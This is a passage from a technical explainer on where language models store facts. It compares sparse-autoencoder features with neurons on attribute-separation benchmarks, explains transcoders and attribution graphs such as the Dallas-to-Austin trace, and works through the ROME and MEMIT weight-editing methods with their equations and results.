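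For this reason, ablation alone cannot identify a feature that holds a fact. If removing the known-entity feature reduced attention to "LeBron James", the probability of "Akron" would fall and ΔProb would be high, as it would for a feature that represents Akron. Repeating the ablations on prompts about other people could distinguish the two. Removing the known-entity feature should also affect predictions of their birthplaces, whereas removing the Akron feature should matter mainly when Akron is the answer.

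The same study found features that seem to track uncertainty about an answer. In the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, one feature responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire's cause remaining under investigation. This feature was stronger just before a wrong answer than just before a correct one in about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Such a feature can help predict errors without containing the correct answer.

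### Changing a city's country but not its continent

A stricter test is to change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. The RAVEL benchmark does this with pairs of prompts about different cities. For "Toronto is a city in the country of", researchers replace some of the model's internal units with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. If these units represent the country, the answer should change from "Canada" to "Japan". The same replacement should not change the answer to a question about Toronto's continent.

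Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested four SAEs at the token for a city's name, using 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model knew. For each SAE, they trained a mask to choose which features to replace, and they did the same for the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. As an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions specifically for this task. The score is the average of the accuracy on the attribute that should change and the accuracy on the one that should stay the same.

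| Units at layer 1 of GPT-2 small | Country changed, continent kept | Continent changed, country kept | Knowledge kept after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 100% |
| Residual stream coordinates | 71 | 72 | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 47–56% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 35–67% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with downstream loss | 59 | 57 | 0–1% |

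The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly when researchers replaced its activation with the SAE's reconstruction and changed nothing else. Three of the four SAEs lost much of the knowledge in this step, so their poor scores are not due only to features that mix the two attributes. The OpenAI SAE kept 95% but still beat the plain coordinates by at most a point or two. At layer 5, it scored 70, slightly below the coordinates.

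The coordinates separated the two attributes little, despite a score of about 72. When the target was the country, the mask replaced 89% of the coordinates. The country then changed correctly in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed correct in only 46%. When the target was the continent, the mask replaced 12%. The country stayed correct in 97% of cases, but the continent changed correctly in only 48%. If slightly under half of the city pairs share a continent, replacing everything in the first test and nothing in the second would produce similar scores. The OpenAI SAE had nearly the same pattern, so its features didn't separate the attributes much either. The high scores for DAS show that separate linear directions exist, so the limitation lies in the units the mask had to choose from.

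In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include a harder version with Gemma-2 2B. They used Gemma Scope SAEs and tested a city's continent, country and language at every layer. They replaced units at either the last token of the city's name or the last token of the prompt. Half of the replacement values came from prompts about another attribute, and half from random Wikipedia sentences that mention a city. The table gives the average accuracy across layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

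| Units in Gemma-2 2B | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Residual stream coordinates | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

The intervention should leave the answer unchanged in half of the cases, so doing nothing would score about 50. SAE features scored clearly above that for continents, but barely above it for countries, even at the best layer. They roughly matched the plain coordinates for continent and language and did worse for country. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for finding such variables. Their "neurons" are also coordinates of a hidden vector, not the hidden units of an MLP layer, so this conclusion does not directly contradict *The Knowledge Microscope*.

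### Actual MLP neurons as competitors

Two later studies compared SAEs with ordinary neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* treated each MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B as a feature, with the neuron's output vector as the feature's direction. For layer 13, it compared these neurons with Gemma Scope's MLP SAE and transcoder, which each have 16,384 features.

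| Layer 13 of Gemma-2 2B | Automatic interpretation | Other attributes unchanged | Target attribute changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.985 | 0.002 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.940 | 0.010 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.952 | 0.012 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.943 | 0.009 |
| Random weights | 0.679 | – | – |

In automatic interpretation, a language model describes a unit and uses the description to predict when the unit is active. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons for each token nearly closed the gap in scores between neurons and SAE features, which suggests that sparsity accounts for much of the difference. But those neurons explained only 16% of the variance in the MLP output, compared with 70% for the SAE. Units in a network with random weights scored 0.679, not far below the trained neurons, so a high score is only modest evidence that a unit reflects something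 the model has learned.

One of the researchers also rated 200 units, 50 of each kind, without knowing where they came from. Eight neurons and 9 SAE features seemed to represent a concept rather than a superficial pattern, while 36 neurons and 35 SAE features were uninterpretable. This agrees with the automatic scores, but the sample is small and the ratings depend on one person's judgement. For 66% of the transcoder features, no neuron wrote in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.3), so the two sets are not simply versions of each other. The transcoder might have separated mixed neurons into clearer parts, or it might have introduced features that the model doesn't use.

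The last two columns come from RAVEL. Interventions on both neurons and SAE features left the other attributes unchanged in over 90% of cases. But they almost never changed the target attribute either (1.2% of cases for neurons and 0.2% for SAE features), so these scores cannot establish which unit separates facts better.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many units a task requires. Their task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits and kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit. Then they replaced all the other units with their average activations and computed

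$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference with only the circuit $C$ intact, with every unit at its average ($\varnothing$), or in the full model $M$. If these values are 3.6, 0 and 4, faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked completeness by replacing the circuit itself and measuring how much of the behaviour remained, which should be close to none.

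In Llama-3.1 8B, circuits of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The architecture gives each neuron a distinct role because its activation is the direct result of a non-linear function, whereas an output coordinate combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. Earlier studies often compared SAE features with output coordinates, which made the features look better than a comparison with neurons would have.

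Arora and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap with RelP, a better way of ranking units. It treats the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates of a run as constants when computing gradients, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making neuron circuits about as sparse as SAE circuits. RelP ranks units using a simplified model, but the final test uses the original one. The paper reports that additional results for Gemma-2 2B and 9B support the same conclusions.

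Grammar is much easier to localise than facts, because the choice is between a singular and a plural verb, and the same few neurons can serve thousands of subjects. Arora and colleagues averaged each unit's effect over 300 training pairs, which suits a mechanism shared by all of them. The same procedure, applied to prompts like "Heaton Park is located in", would mainly find neurons that help with any question about location. Neurons that link this park to Manchester might matter for only one prompt and would rank low in the average.

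### Why the results disagree

| Study | Units compared with SAE features | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | Lowering a fact's probability | Features had much larger effects |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Residual stream coordinates | Separating country from continent | Best SAE matched coordinates |
| Mueller and colleagues | Residual stream coordinates | Separating three attributes of cities | Features no better, worse for country |
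| *Transformer Key-Value Memories* | MLP neurons | Interpretation and attribute changes | Small differences |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neurons and output coordinates | Subject-verb agreement | Neurons about as sparse as features |

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "neuron", which can refer to a residual stream coordinate or an MLP neuron. Comparing SAE features with residual stream coordinates does not show how they compare with MLP neurons. In principle, residual stream coordinates should be the easiest baseline to beat, because most of the architecture does not favour them over other directions. SAE features still failed to beat them in the attribute tests, which counts more against SAE features than a draw with MLP neurons would have.

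The tasks also measure different properties. For example, removing a hypothetical feature that represents the identity of Paris could greatly lower the probability of "France", giving a large ΔProb in the test that Chen and colleagues used. Replacing it with the equivalent feature for Tokyo would change the country to Japan, but it would also change the continent and the language, so the feature would score poorly on RAVEL. Both results can be correct, because a large ΔProb requires only that the model depends on the feature, while a good RAVEL score requires the feature to represent one attribute and no other.

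How the units are chosen also matters. Chen and colleagues selected features by how active they were and neurons by gradients, and only the feature ablations included the SAE's reconstruction error. The attribute tests used a trained mask for both neurons and features. Arora and colleagues found that the gap between neurons and features depended on the ranking method, so *The Knowledge Microscope* might have found a smaller difference if it had selected neurons better.

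Changing MLP units at layer 13 may have had so little effect on attributes because earlier MLP layers had already added a city's country to the residual stream. Changing layer 13's MLP output would leave that information in place, whereas replacing part of the residual stream can overwrite it. This explanation fits the evidence that several layers contribute to recall.

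## Tracing a fact through a graph of features

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output describes what the layer wrote, but not how it computed it. In the toy model of the Eiffel Tower, the MLP output at "Tower" was $(0, 0, 3, 4)$. An SAE could split this into a "Paris" feature with a strength of 3 and an "iron" feature with a strength of 4, but neither number shows that the tower's name in the input produced them. Finding that out would require working back through the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own non-linear function. The resulting circuit is either too large to understand or valid only for the input being studied.

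### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the neurons by reading the layer's input $x$ and predicting its output:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

As in an SAE, the function $f$ sets the strengths of most features to zero. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives a common training loss, which adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error:

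$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} - \text{MLP}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

In the toy model, the input at "Tower" is $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. A transcoder feature that reads along $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ has a strength of 2. If it writes $(0, 0, 1.5, 2)$ per unit of strength, it produces the whole output, $(0, 0, 3, 4)$, and connects the tower directly to Paris and iron. But the transcoder uses one feature where the layer uses two neurons, so a transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it in the same way.

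Let $d_i$ be the vector that feature $i$ writes and $e_j$ the vector that a feature $j$ in a later layer reads. Ignoring normalisation, feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to feature $j$ at the same token. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that only $z_i$ depends on the prompt, since $d_i \cdot e_j$ comes from the transcoders' weights.

### Why the effects become linear

Two other parts of a transformer are non-linear: the softmax that determines the attention weights, and the division in each normalisation step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, record the attention weights and the denominators in an ordinary run and then treat them as constants. Every route from one feature to a later one then consists only of multiplications by fixed numbers and matrices, and the routes add up. The total effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

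$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$. The matrix $J$ describes how a change in the residual stream where $s$ writes would alter the stream where $t$ reads, through attention heads and the stream itself but not through other MLP layers.

These effects and a bias add up to the encoder's output for $t$ before the threshold. If a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.2 from a "Texas" feature and 0.7 from everything else, its strength is 1.9. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum is 0.7, which is below the threshold, so its strength is 0. The effects are therefore linear only before the threshold is applied.

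Because attention is frozen, the calculation shows what a head moved but not why it attended to that token. A graph would therefore omit the effect that familiarity features in Gemma-2 seem to have on how strongly extraction heads attend to a name.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, the prediction is

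$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter graphs. On a prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read but less reliable for showing where the model stores the fact, because a feature in layer 1 can represent computation that happens in later MLP layers.

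### A graph for the capital of Texas

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires two associations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might also have memorised a direct link between the two cities. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source tool that can trace this prompt in Gemma-2 2B:

1. It runs the prompt and records the attention weights, the normalisation denominators, and the input and output of every MLP layer.
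2. It applies the transcoders at every layer and token. Each active feature becomes a node, as does each token embedding. An error node at each layer and token holds the part of the MLP output that the transcoders miss.
3. It adds nodes for the likeliest next tokens, stopping at ten or at 95% of the probability, whichever comes first.
4. It calculates the edges with one backward pass from each output or feature node.
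5. It estimates each node's influence on the output over all paths and removes the least influential nodes and edges.
6. A researcher looks at the texts on which the remaining features are active, labels the features, and groups those with similar roles.

In the fifth step, the tool takes the absolute values of the edges and scales those entering each node to sum to one. If an "Austin" feature supplies 0.7 of the input to the "Austin" output, and a "Texas" feature supplies 0.6 of the input to the "Austin" feature, the "Texas" feature has an influence of 0.42 along this path. By default, the tool keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98%, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page.

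In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) first built this graph for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dallas features activated Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals. Both paths led to "Austin", as did a shortcut directly from Dallas.

Hanna and colleagues found the Texas step in Gemma-2 2B too. Their text describes cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, but the public graph they link to uses the single-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. It contains these groups:

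| Label | Token | Layers of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Capital cities | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| Preposition followed by a place name | "is" | 18, 19 |

The Texas features are all active at "Dallas", the last subject token, as the account of subject enrichment predicts. They span layers 4 to 20, so the graph doesn't identify a single layer where the model retrieves the state. The later features may only strengthen or reformat what the earlier ones wrote. One Texas feature from layer 20 is also active at "is", which suggests that information about Texas reaches the end of the prompt and that at least part of the step from Texas to Austin happens there.

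### Testing the graph by steering

A graph describes the transcoders' version of the model, so researchers test it by changing features in the real model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. Suppressing the "capital" features instead weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

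Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2 2B. They intervened on layers 16 to 21, multiplying the strengths of the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original strengths. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%. Their chart shows a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In a Neuronpedia demonstration from *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), suppressing the "capital" step made the model answer "Texas", and suppressing the Texas step made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York.

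These results are good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state to choose the capital. They are weaker evidence about which weights link Dallas to Texas, because the swap replaces the result of that step. The interventions are also strong, and researchers often choose the layers that give the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some agreement between graph and experiment is trivial. Their method fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

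Ameisen and colleagues also traced a one-step fact, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", in an 18-layer model. One path ran from the words "plays" and "sport" and promoted several sports, while another ran from the name and promoted basketball. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other path, which fits the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. The group of features at "Jordan" was more mixed and included a layer 1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features.

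In a small experiment posted on a forum, the effect of such an intervention depended heavily on its strength. The experiment added 4,697 transcoder features to a prompt about an invented "Michael Batkin". These features were active in Gemma-2 2B for Michael Jordan but not for Batkin. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at twice the features' usual strength, but fell to 1.6% at five times. The English test used only this one pair of names. Removing the same features from the Jordan prompt did about as much damage as removing 4,697 random ones.

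### What error nodes and pruning leave out

The graph reproduces the model's activations exactly only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. These nodes have no incoming edges, so if the transcoder fails to capture the MLP computation that links Dallas to Texas, Texas appears in the graph without a cause. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their best cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model without correcting for these errors, it gave the same top token as the model on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model.

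Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In a chain of three steps where every node receives 20% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. The replacement score can therefore be low for long chains even when errors contribute little at each step.

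Pruning removes more of the computation from the graph. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Pruning probably makes facts look more concentrated than they are. If a hundred features each add a little to "Texas", pruning may remove most of them and leave a few strong features. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a fact may depend on a feature being suppressed.

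Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, adds that a graph traces how a model handled one prompt. The graph can show the steps from Dallas to Austin, but it cannot directly show how models store facts in general.

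### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

Even a pruned graph contains many unlabelled features. To find the ones connected with a particular fact, Friedman and Song edit the fact and look for features that change. Their main example uses MEMIT, the weight-editing method, to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome in Gemma-2 2B. They edit one fact per copy of the model, always in layers 3 to 10, which they chose with a causal trace.

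They then build one graph for the original model and another for the edited one, using the same prompt. Both graphs use the same cross-layer transcoder, which has 426,000 features and was trained on the unedited model, so a feature number means the same in each. For a feature at a given token, they calculate

$$\delta = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{\max(a_{\text{after}},\, a_{\text{before}})}$$

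A $\delta$ of 1 means the feature appeared after the edit, and −1 means it disappeared. Features are ranked by $|\delta|\,|\Delta I|$, where $\Delta I$ is the feature's influence on "Rome" in the edited graph minus its influence on "Paris" in the original.

Across 500 edits of CounterFact facts, 94.4% of the features in the edited graphs were new, and 27.2% of those in the original graphs had disappeared. If these shares are typical of individual edits, an edited graph has about 13 times as many feature nodes as the original. This looks more like a disturbance that activates large parts of the dictionary than an exchange of Paris features for Rome features.

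As a control, Friedman and Song measured how much features moved on prompts about other subjects with the same relation and original answer, such as other landmarks in Paris. The edit should not change those facts. Keeping only features that moved more than 99% of features did on these control prompts reduced the shares to 14.0% and 3.2%.

They also used 20 edits to check whether the transcoder still described the edited model. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. Neither changed much on the control prompts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model barely helped, although it stopped after only 100 steps because the model's general predictions were already as good as before.

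### Do the selected features matter?

To test the selected features, Friedman and Song changed them in the unedited model. They activated features that had appeared, to see whether this raised the new answer, and suppressed features that had disappeared, to see whether this lowered the old one. For each of 24 edits, they changed the top 5% of features in each group together. They mainly compared these with an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on the relevant answer. The table gives the change in the answer's logit relative to the average logit of the vocabulary.

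| Test | Chosen by Circuit-Diff | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer, with the 99% filter | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with the 99% filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Features chosen at random or by activation strength did substantially worse. The absolute effect sizes are optimistic, because Friedman and Song tried strengths of up to eight times a feature's activation in either direction and kept the best combination of strength and layers for each set. They did this for every set, so the comparison is still fair.

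Circuit-Diff thus has an advantage in finding features that produce the new answer. In a subset of 12 edits, without the filter, it beat the influence ranking on 9 to 11 of them, depending on how many features were changed. It has little or no advantage for the old answer. The influence ranking for the old answer comes entirely from the original model's graph, so an ordinary attribution graph located the features supporting "Paris" about as well, without any edit.

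Changing single features had little effect. In most of these single-feature tests, which covered 8 edits, the influence ranking did better. Friedman and Song also tried five other ways of scoring the changes. Four performed like the main score, and the fifth, which used only the shift in a feature's outgoing edges, did no better than chance.

Many of the selected features are recognisable. In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared include one that responds to the Louvre and another that responds to the events of 1789. Those that appeared respond to Rome, Romulus and Remus, or rival popes. Friedman and Song conclude that the method finds knowledge surrounding the answer as well as the answer. But the top 15 features that disappeared include some whose strongest examples concern Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem, so part of the list may reflect locations in general.

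### Does the change show where "Paris" was stored?

Most of the features that disappeared were at the end of the prompt, in layers 15 to 25, or at the words "in the". Features for Paris would stop activating at the end of the prompt after any edit that made the model answer "Rome", wherever the original association was stored.

The features that appeared formed a band at "Tower" in layers 7 to 10, with more at the end of the prompt. Edits about the Taj Mahal's religion and the maker of the Pentium II gave the same pattern. The band at "Tower" is within the layers that Friedman and Song chose to edit, so it shows where MEMIT wrote the new fact. They report no comparison with edits to other layers, which could show whether the band moves with the edit. Some features in the band also seem to depend on the editing method. One uninterpretable feature in layer 7 was among the top features for 12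 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated facts.

The transcoder misses part of the change. Layer 3 is the first edited layer, so its input and active transcoder features are the same before and after the edit. The layer's output has changed, but the transcoder still predicts the old one. The difference goes into an error node, and only features in later layers can respond to it. The new association therefore enters the graph through error nodes, which researchers cannot interpret. This is consistent with the large fall in the replacement score.

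The edit may not have removed the old association. Erasing Paris at "Tower" might have made many features for Paris disappear at that token, but the losses were concentrated elsewhere. The edited layers could instead be adding a signal for Rome that overrides an intact link to Paris. The transcoder may also lack suitable features for Paris at that position, so the graphs alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

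## Editing weights to test where a fact is stored

Editing a model's weights is one way to test where a fact is stored. If certain weights store the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, changing them should change the model's answer about the tower's location, however the question is worded, without affecting its answer about the Louvre. Changing other weights should work badly or not at all. FeatureErase relied on this reasoning when it used SAE features to choose which Gemma-2 weights to change. A changed answer is not conclusive, though, because an edit could also produce it by overriding the link to Paris while leaving that link intact.

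### ROME rewrites one association in one layer

After causal tracing, Meng and colleagues used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their proposal that middle MLP layers recall facts at the last subject token. ROME changes only $W$, the output matrix of one MLP layer, whose columns are the vectors that the neurons write. It treats $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the list of all neuron activations at the last subject token, and the value is the layer's output, $Wk$. The key and value therefore belong to the whole layer, unlike in the older key-value account, where each neuron had its own.

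The derivation assumes that training has fitted $W$ to many such pairs. With the old keys as the columns of $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, the matrix $W$ minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V \rVert^2$, which implies

$$W C = V K^{\top}, \qquad C = K K^{\top}$$

The edit adds a new pair, $k_*$ for the tower and $v_*$ for its new location. ROME looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible while satisfying $\hat{W} k_* = v_*$ exactly. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for this constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

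$$\hat{W} C = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, so

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the change the edit must make to the output. $C$ records how strongly the neurons fire, alone and together, on other inputs. The keys from training are unavailable, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. The change to $W$ has rank one because all its rows are multiples of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$.

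To obtain $k_*$, they placed each of 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaged the neurons' activations at the name's last token. To find $v_*$, they substituted a trial vector for the layer's output at "Tower" and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave "Rome" a high probability. A penalty kept the predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the model would still describe it as a tower.

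### An example with two neurons

Suppose the layer has two neurons and its output has two coordinates, "Paris" and "Rome":

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The current output for the tower is $(2.5, 0.5)$, so the edit has to add $(-2.5, 2.5)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$, the multiplier is $\Lambda = (-2, 2)$, and

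$$\hat{W} = W + \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -2 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The tower's key now produces $(0, 3)$, as required. The edit changed neuron 2 four times as much as neuron 1, because neuron 1 is more active on other text and changing it would affect more of that text. For a subject that activates only neuron 1, with the key $(1, 0)$, the output goes from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 1)$. If the edit had ignored $C$ and changed both neurons equally, each coordinate of that output would have moved by 1.25 instead of 0.5.

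ROME edits the output matrix of one MLP layer. The edit is a rank-one change, which generally alters nearly all of the matrix's weights (about 21 million in Gemma-2 2B), so it does not put the fact in a small part of the layer.

### What ROME's success shows

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records, editing GPT-2 XL to give a false answer for each. The first two columns of results show how often the false answer became more likely than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more likely for similar subjects with the same true answer, such as other landmarks in Paris.

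| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Finetuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to new wordings without much damage to similar subjects. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. However, the unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22% of cases, so some edits had no correct fact to replace.

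They also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. The edits generalised best at the last subject token and around layer 18, close to where the MLP effects peaked in their causal trace. They took this as confirmation that they had used the trace to find where the model stores facts.

That conclusion is too strong because ROME uses gradient descent to find any vector $v_*$ that makes the model output "Rome", and this vector need not resemble what the layer wrote before the edit. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to a suitable vector at that position. Restoring an activation shows much the same thing.

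The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the city the model gives for the Space Needle does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Changing that completion takes a second edit. ROME rewrites a link from a name to an attribute, and a fact in the ordinary sense may involve several such links.

### MEMIT spreads the change over several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* extends this approach to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between old and new associations. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and the outputs they should produce as the columns of $M_1$, the change to one layer's matrix is

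$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

$R$ contains the changes still needed in the outputs. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over a sample of text, multiplied by a constant that determines how much the old associations count. In the two-neuron example, with $C_0 = C$, MEMIT would move the tower's output only 56% of the way to its target, to about $(1.1, 1.9)$.

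To divide the work between layers, MEMIT first chooses a target $z$ for the residual stream at the last subject token after the highest edited layer, $L$. It finds $z$ by gradient descent, much as ROME finds $v_*$. Then it edits the layers from the lowest upwards. If $h^L$ is the current vector after layer $L$, layer $l$ receives the task of adding

$$r^l = \frac{z - h^L}{L - l + 1}$$

Friedman and Song edited eight layers of Gemma-2 2B, layers 3 to 10. Layer 3 should add an eighth of the gap, layer 4 a seventh of what then remains, and so on until layer 10 adds everything that is left. If every layer added its share, each would contribute an eighth of the total. But editing layer 3 also changes the inputs to later layers, so MEMIT runs the model again after each edit and recalculates the gap.

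After 10,000 CounterFact edits to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the reworded ones. It still preferred the true answer for 73.7% of similar subjects, down from 83.5% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in succession left all three figures close to 50%. These results show that the six layers can hold thousands of new associations, but not that pretraining stored the old ones there.

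### Gemma-2 discards the length of the written value

Both methods were designed for models in which an MLP layer's output goes straight into the residual stream. Gemma-2 applies a second normalisation to that output before adding it, so only the direction of the written value matters. With the learned gains at 1, the edited output $(0, 3)$ from the two-neuron example adds about $(0, 1.41)$ to the stream, and $(0, 30)$ would add the same. If researchers optimise $v_*$ as the raw output, its length is arbitrary, and a needlessly long $v_*$ requires a larger change to $W$, which disturbs other subjects more. If they optimise the normalised output instead, they have to divide it by the gains before writing it into $W$, and the layer can only produce vectors that have one fixed length after that division.

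For MEMIT, normalisation affects how the edit is divided between layers. The method adds each layer's share, $r^l$, to the layer's raw output and assumes that the stream changes by the same amount. Suppose a layer's raw output is $(2.5, 0.5)$ and its share is $(-1, 1)$. The new raw output is $(1.5, 1.5)$, but the layer's contribution to the stream goes from $(1.39, 0.28)$ to $(1, 1)$, a change of $(-0.39, 0.72)$. Later layers can make up for the difference because MEMIT recalculates the gap, but no later layer can correct the last one. Without an adjustment for the normalisation, the layers' real shares could be quite unequal. An edit can still work, and Friedman and Song did edit Gemma-2 2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the normalisation makes it harder to tell how much each of the eight layers contributes to the new answer.

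### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

Meng and colleagues had found that edits worked best, on average, in roughly the layers where average tracing effects were largest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether this also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and found that many had their largest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If the trace shows where the model stores a fact, editing layer 6 should work less well for these facts.

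They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

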